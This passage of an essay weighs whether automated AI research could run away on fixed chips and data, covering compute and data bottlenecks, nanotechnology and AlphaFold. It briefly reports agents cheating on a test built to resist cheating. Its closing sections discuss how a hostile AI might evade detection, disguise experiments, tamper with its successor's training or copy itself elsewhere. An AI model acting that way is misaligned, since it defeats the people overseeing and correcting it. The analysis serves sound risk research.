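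Reinforcement learning may also explain an earlier acceleration that people have attributed to automated AI research. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. If AI agents had caused the second acceleration, one might expect it to add to the first. Instead, each company sped up once, as it would if both had adopted the same kind of reasoning training at different times. This explanation fits the capability scores better than it fits OpenAI's loss record, which excludes that stage of training.

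Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, less than outsiders had usually estimated. Yet Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both claims can be true because finding a more efficient way to train a model can take a great many experiments.

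METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides more direct evidence from a pilot experiment. Researchers randomly assigned people to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave everyone eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Random assignment makes it likely that the model caused the difference, but the task has a clear score, and agents already do best on tasks of that kind.

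### Would computing power limit the loop?

A software intelligence explosion would be a period of ever faster AI progress on a fixed stock of chips. This is the version of recursive self-improvement that depends least on the outside world, because new chips need factories. Economists describe it with the equation

growth rate of A = A^(−β) × F^λ.

A is the quality of AI software, such as the capability it gets from each unit of computing power, and F is the total research effort. The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how well extra effort turns into progress. If AI does all the research and twice as efficient software can run twice as many AI researchers, F grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so progress accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

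If software has improved at a steady rate, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Suppose that computing counts for two-thirds of research effort, roughly its share of research spending, and that software efficiency tripled each year. Then

r = ln 3 / (0.67 ln 3.7 + 0.33 ln 2.3) ≈ 0.95.

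This estimate of r is just below the threshold of 1, but small changes in the data can raise it above 1. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that software efficiency grows about sixfold a year, which would raise r to about 1.6. Estimates that use the number of published papers to measure research effort also tend to be above 1.

Sceptics object that this calculation increases the number of AI researchers but not the computing power they need for experiments. If computing counts for two-thirds of research effort and its supply is fixed, doubling the number of researchers multiplies research effort by only 2^(1/3), an increase of 26%. The effective value of r falls by a factor of three, to about 0.3 or 0.5, and progress slows. Computing could limit progress even more if researchers are a poor substitute for it. The table shows how much research effort would rise, on the same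 chips, under three assumptions about substitution.

| Elasticity of substitution | 1,000 times as many researchers | 1,000,000 times as many | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | 4.2 times | 6.5 times | 7.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |

The main reply is that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If a new method trains the same model with half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Both parts of F then grow in proportion to A, the penalty disappears, and r returns to its original value. More capable researchers might also learn more from each experiment by choosing experiments well and stopping failed ones early.

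The reply works only if researchers can keep learning from experiments of about the same size. If they need to test ideas on models close to the best available, they will use each gain in efficiency to run larger experiments, not more of them. The evidence is mixed. Runs of less than half an hour were enough to show Muon's advantage, but a small experiment would have understated the transformer's. DeepScientist needed about 52 tests for each success, which is practical when a test takes a few hours. Weng and colleagues consider this kind of search impractical for pretraining large models, where one test can take months.

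Factors other than computing could also slow the loop. Kirgis and colleagues cite Amdahl's law, the principle that the slowest part of a process limits its overall speed. If agents did 90% of the work a hundred times faster but the remaining 10% still took as long as before, research would go only about nine times faster. Agents already do well at making existing systems more efficient, but that last 10% could include an unsolved problem such as judging which questions are worth pursuing.

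Past data cannot settle the dispute. AI companies borrow ideas from universities and from each other, so their own staff and chips account for only part of the research behind their progress. Economists also designed the equation for economies in which research grows by a few percent a year, not for a sudden thousandfold increase. The equation also represents an increase in AI capability as an increase in the number of AIs, although a million mediocre researchers might never find what one very good researcher would.

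Two experiments could provide better evidence of how much fixed hardware limits AI research. One would randomly assign different amounts of computing power to comparable research teams and compare how much they discover. The other would take methods that improved small models and measure how many still work on much larger ones. If teams with a tenth of the computing power found nearly as much, and most of their methods worked at scale, fixed hardware would be a weak constraint. Checking this at the largest scale requires paying for a training run of that size, which only a few companies can do.

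### What the measures leave out

The relative contributions of algorithms and data bear on whether the loop could run in isolation. Patel and Han (2026) measured them separately, at a small scale, in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They combined training methods published each year from 2019 to 2025 with text collections from the same years, trained models on the combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient.

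Some of the better data came from smarter filtering, which an isolated data centre could keep improving, and some came from collecting more of the web, which it could not do. The experiment does not show how much each contributed, and its largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of the 10²⁶ that Kaplan mentions. Even so, its results give some reason to doubt that past progress in AI came from computer experiments alone.

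AI research in a data centre is an empirical science because a training run can show that an idea doesn't work, even if every researcher believed in it. But the research observes how a program performs on a chosen test. OpenAI's loss measures how well a model predicts OpenAI's code, and the score that Claude's agents raised to 0.97 measures agreement with a fixed set of human preferences. Neither would change if the code stopped being useful or people began to prefer different answers. Determining whether a better score also means better medicine or physics requires data from those fields.

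Wen and colleagues conclude that designing good measures is becoming the main difficulty in this kind of research, in place of coming up with ideas and testing them. They had worked hard to make their own test resistant to cheating, but the agents still found ways to cheat.

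## What an isolated data centre could learn about the world

A data centre can test a new training method by running it, but many risk scenarios assume more than this. In them, a company automates its AI research, and the systems improve themselves in private until they are better than people at nearly everything. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects the full automation of AI research and writes in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that it would lead to a nearly unforecastable future. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario from 2025, predicts systems far better than the best people at every cognitive task within a year of the full automation of coding.

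In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), the writer Tom Reed accepts that AI systems are starting to build themselves, but doubts that this would quickly make them superintelligent in other fields. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people start aiming at it. Reed expects an isolated AI to keep getting better at its own tests and to get much less good at anything outside the data centre.

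### Reed's argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. An AI cannot get good at most tasks without practising them.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need for this practice.
3. More efficient learning would not help, because for most tasks the data do not exist.
4. Simulations and synthetic data cannot fill the gap.
5. AI will therefore acquire most abilities only by working in the real economy.

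To support the first premise, Reed points to the uneven abilities of AI models. They could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses. Companies train them in purpose-built practice environments. Mechanize, a firm that makes these, says an engineer spends a week building each one to fix a single observed failure. Reed thinks nobody would bother with this if skills transferred easily. This is fair evidence about current training methods, but automated researchers would be trying to invent better ones.

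The next two premises depend on a difference between code and most other work. A program is text, so the internet contains the work itself, whereas for most jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Learning a thousand times as much from each example would not help, because there are no examples of the work to learn from.

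Reed admits that this is partly a guess, and "no examples" is often an exaggeration. Company accounts, court records and hospital files record a lot about what people did and how it turned out. The biological archives that Claude and Kosmos searched still contained plenty to discover. But Reed is probably right that no AI company has data showing which of several new drone designs would help Ukraine most.

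Reed gives two reasons why simulation cannot supply the missing practice. One is that the AI could not tell whether it was improving. Human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept, even though programming has unusually good tests. An AI would find it much harder to judge whether its successor had become better at winning elections.

The other reason comes from the economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner could have the knowledge that a market draws from millions of people. Reed thinks some of the relevant preferences do not exist until people have something to choose between, so nobody could have recorded them. Reed is less sure of this argument, which overlooks that people who start companies do not know what customers will want either. An AI would not always guess right, but it could still guess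 better than a human founder and correct its mistakes sooner.

Herbie Bradley, an AI researcher whom Reed quotes, also rejects the idea that an AI company is a "black box separate from the world". Bradley adds that the mix of tasks in the economy may shift as AI takes over some of them. If so, even a complete record of today's work would go out of date.

### How much data a learner needs

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shares Reed's doubts about isolated progress but attributes the problem more to how models learn. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood. The largest models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. A model trained on 100 trillion has had 500,000 times as many tokens as the person.

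Bigger models learn more from each token, but this would not close the gap. The 2022 experiments on model size produced a formula for a model's loss,

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. In a model that makes the best use of its computing power, the term with N is about 82% as large as the term with D. An infinitely large model would lose the N term altogether, so the D term could grow 1.82-fold without raising the loss. The model could therefore manage with

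1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

times less data. Patel concludes that people must be on a different curve, which only a new way of learning could reach.

AI companies hope that automated researchers will find a way for AI to learn as a child does. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, called it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had worked on for most of a century. That argument looks weaker now that Claude has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis without learning the way a child does. The newsletter Interconnects objects to the assumption that AI has to resemble people. A data centre can at least measure progress on this problem by counting how many examples a new method needs.

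Patel expects AI that learns as humans do within a decade or two, and thinks its effect will be enormous. Copies of one AI could work in thousands of jobs and pool what they learn. But he expects diminishing returns, since the first thousand AI consultants would learn much more from their work than the next thousand.

### A good learner that has not learned the job

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is the fullest reply to the data objection. It grants that trained networks transfer badly between tasks, but argues that the algorithms used to train them transfer well. A network that has mastered chess cannot play Go, but the algorithm that trained it can also master Go. Researchers designed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. Similarly, the human brain evolved on the savannah, and people now use it for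 string theory.

Forethought therefore expects the data centre to produce a system that learns very well, rather than one that already knows every job. The AI could develop a learning method on mathematics and programming, then test it on something quite different, such as a computer game or specialised accounting software. If the method transferred between such different tasks, it would probably transfer to other work too. At least for tasks that a computer can score, such tests answer Reed's complaint that isolated researchers could not tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one.

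The learner would then need real data. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras, four months would produce about 300 years of experience per occupation. It guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn most of the work within a year. Companies might refuse to hand over data that give them an advantage, but an AI company could pay them very well or train a separate model for each client.

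Forethought and Reed agree that an isolated AI would lack much of the knowledge it needed, but they disagree about how long it would take to get it. Forethought's estimate seems plausible for work that gives quick feedback, such as bookkeeping, but is less convincing for slow work. A thousand four-month recordings add up to 300 years, but none of them follows a five-year drug trial from the first decision to the result.

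Forethought also concedes that missing data would slow the self-improvement itself. Once AI surpasses human experts, it has no better demonstrations to copy. New methods also arrive without the millions of tutorials and programs that taught models the old ones. Forethought would be surprised if all this more than doubled the time required, and it argues that progress could still accelerate. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. This works only if the handicap stays the same. If it doubled with each step, every improvement would take equally long and the acceleration would disappear. (Forethought treats the shortage of computing power for experiments as a separate problem.)

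### Thinking harder and testing faster

Physical science needs more than recordings of people at work. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer objections like Kelly's in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that even very intelligent minds must sometimes wait for results, but argue that thought can replace many experiments and improve the rest. A fast thinker might find the answer in old observations. It could also run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel, or combine several tests into one and do the hard work of separating the results.

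Engineers already do something like this when tests are expensive. People who build space probes cannot release something that half works and fix it later, as programmers do, so they think much longer before launch and include instruments that they can use for experiments nobody has thought of yet.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest building a device that works whichever theory turns out to be true. Their example is early GPS satellites, which carried one clock setting that allowed for general relativity and one that did not. This is practical for a single uncertainty. With ten independent yes-or-no uncertainties, the device would have to work in 1,024 situations.

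Their main historical example is general relativity. They argue that an eight-year wait for the eclipse test did not delay science, because careful thinkers could already tell from Mercury's orbit that the theory was right. But the eight years are counted from Einstein's 1911 prediction, which was mistaken. The test came less than four years after he finished the theory. The example supports their point about the value of old data, though it also shows why a brilliant physicist's prediction still needed a test.

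Amodei gives more weight to the outside world, expecting slow experiments, missing data, chaotic systems, human rules and physical laws all to limit what intelligence can do. Chaos, for example, sets a limit that thinking cannot remove. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately extends the useful forecast by only about ten days. Like Kelly, Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help particle physicists much without a bigger accelerator.

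Amodei bases his optimism about biology on the discovery of new tools. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter cells, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at ten times the rate. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a forum discussion of the essay, thinks even this is too cautious, because nobody can be confident that AI would not get around most of the limits he describes. That is true, but this uncertainty is not a reason to expect AI to get around any particular limit.

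Amodei's virtual biologist would also direct its own laboratory work, much as the A-Lab's software does. This is a strong reply to the claim that AI can only analyse other people's data. But an AI that directs experiments is no longer isolated from the laboratory, and it has to wait for cells to grow, as human researchers do.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the outside world to slow AI much more. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that useful applications develop through long cycles of real use, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars needed years on public roads, and organisations hold a lot of unwritten knowledge. The disagreement arises partly because Amodei and Forethought imagine AI systems that can do a whole job, including introducing AI, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and institutions to keep control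 of the pace. An AI that learned to drive in 20 hours, as a teenager can, would weaken their case considerably, although regulators might still want years of road testing.

### Nanotechnology without trial and error

One much-disputed scenario involves molecular nanotechnology, machines the size of molecules that could build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that designs proteins on a computer, orders them from commercial laboratories and has somebody mix them. The proteins form a simple machine that builds better ones, and the AI soon stops depending on people. Kelly rejected an early version of this plan on The Technium. Yudkowsky presents the plan as a lower bound and expects a real superintelligence to find something better.

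The plan needs very little laboratory work, but that work has to succeed on almost the first attempt. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), titotal, the physicist who criticised the webcam claim, looked at how such research had gone so far. In the early 2000s a group of mostly theoretical researchers began planning a tiny factory made of diamond-like material. They hoped to have commercial versions by 2030.

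One of their papers simulated a basic step, in which a tool places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and lets go. Letting go is difficult because the tool has to form a chemical bond with the atoms to carry them. Four times out of five, the atoms stayed attached to the tool when it pulled away. A later paper used a more advanced simulation and reported that the same tool worked every time, which titotal finds hard to believe.

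An experiment could have decided between the two simulations, but nobody managed to do one. The theorists had spent years comparing tools for diamond, but the project's only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on it after ten months. Its surface is so hard to image that the team could not have seen whether the atoms had stayed in place. They switched to silicon and used a fine tip to operate a switch made of a few atoms.

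Specialists disagree about where to start. The "soft" route builds on biological molecules, and the "hard" route moves atoms with instruments. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that Eric Drexler, who first championed the field, preferred the soft route, while Moriarty was more enthusiastic about the hard one.

### The cost of simulating atoms

titotal doubts that better theory could make the experiments unnecessary, because the quantum equations are too hard to solve exactly. Suppose a computer represents space by ten points in each direction. An exact description of N electrons then takes 10³ᴺ numbers. One sodium and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them, so the description needs 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the visible universe.

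Approximations such as DFT take much less computing time, but in a typical version that time still grows with the cube of the number of electrons. If 100 electrons take a minute, 10,000 take about two years. With a more accurate method, the time grows with the fourth power. If 100 electrons take 100 minutes, 10,000 take 19,000 years.

Known methods need this much computation, but nobody has proved that much better ones are impossible. A designer also does not have to predict how every material behaves. Engineers choose stiff beams partly because their behaviour is easy to calculate, and an AI could look for molecular parts that are similarly easy to predict. But if a machine made from those parts depends on 20 independent predictions, each with a 95% chance of being right, it has only a 36% chance of working first time. Researchers who can test each part separately would find the faulty one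 and replace it.

titotal guesses that nanotechnology of this kind is at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it is possible at all. This estimate sets aside an intelligence explosion, and several readers complained that the post therefore missed the point of Yudkowsky's scenario. Its history does show that good simulations can be a poor guide to what works, but it cannot show how much better a superintelligence would do. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes a more useful way to argue about such cases: pick one technology, state exactly what the AI can do and what equipment it has, and estimate how long it would take. For nanotechnology, a good estimate would have to include the number of failed attempts.

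### What protein prediction shows

Yudkowsky has a good counterexample to arguments that a problem would take too much computation to solve. Critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and he remarks that this doubt has become less common since DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape. If each of 100 links could take three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, far too many to search. Yet in 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted many proteins' shapes about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. The test was fair because its organisers used newly measured structures that they had not yet released.

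AlphaFold 2 learned to predict protein shapes from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over about 50 years, and from the genetic sequences of many species, rather than by simulating every atom. The sequences contain clues about shape because when two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other. Evolution also favoured proteins that fold reliably, which made their shapes easier to predict.

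AlphaFold 2's success shows that a problem's answer can be easy to predict, given enough examples, even when calculating it exactly is infeasible. This counts against the argument that AI could never design working molecules because quantum chemistry requires too much computation. AlphaFold 2 also produced new knowledge from old observations, since it could predict the shape of a protein that nobody had measured.

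It does not show that an AI could do the same without the measurements. There are no working examples of molecular factories, let alone an archive of 170,000. Knowing a protein's shape is also far from knowing how it will move, what it will stick to and whether it will do a job inside a larger machine. This is why the proteins Claude designed to attach to particular targets went to outside companies for testing.

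### What the objection would change about risk

If the objection holds, dangers that require new physical knowledge will arrive more slowly. An AI that needed novel materials or machines would have to build prototypes, wait and try again. It might also reveal itself, because it would have to order supplies, rent equipment and involve people. titotal thinks there is a very good chance of detecting such a project if somebody is looking.

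The chance that the AI's experiments attract attention depends on how many it needs. If each one independently has a 2% chance of being noticed, the chance that at least one is noticed is 87% for 100 experiments but only 18% for ten. A better reasoner would need fewer experiments, so it would work faster and give less warning. The AI might also disguise its experiments. The forum post *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* replies that unrelated experiments would teach the AI little, because most of what it needed to learn would be specific to nanomachines. The post presents this as a reason to expect a delay, and accepts that people would still have to make AI systems safe.

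The public would also notice anyone taking Forethought's route to general ability, which involves fitting cameras to a thousand people in every occupation. A company that already had its customers' data might need to collect less.

A flaw in the nanotechnology scenario does not rule out other plans, and readers of titotal's post argued about how much it should reassure anyone. Suppose a hostile AI has ten independent ways to cause a catastrophe, each with a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 89%, and removing one way lowers it only to 87%. If the AI has only two such ways, removing one lowers the chance from 36% to 20%. A flaw in one plan is therefore more reassuring if that plan was among the best anyone had thought of, and if the others share the flaw.

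Many of the dangers of AI do not depend on new data from the outside world. An AI can practise breaking into software on copies in its own data centre, where running the program shows whether the attack worked. It can also misuse knowledge that people have already tested and published. Persuasion does depend on how people react, but models have read a vast amount of human argument, and they get the practice that Reed considers essential when companies release them to the public. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI points out that millions of copies working towards a shared goal would be dangerous even if a lack of data kept each copy from becoming much more capable.

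Reed suggests that policymakers may be paying too much attention to AI research inside companies and too little to who holds valuable data. The advice about data is sensible if he is right about where abilities come from. But it does not follow that research inside companies deserves less attention, because by his own argument an isolated AI would improve fastest at programming. An AI that programs well could tamper with the training of its successor, or copy itself to computers elsewhere, without learning anything new about the physical world.
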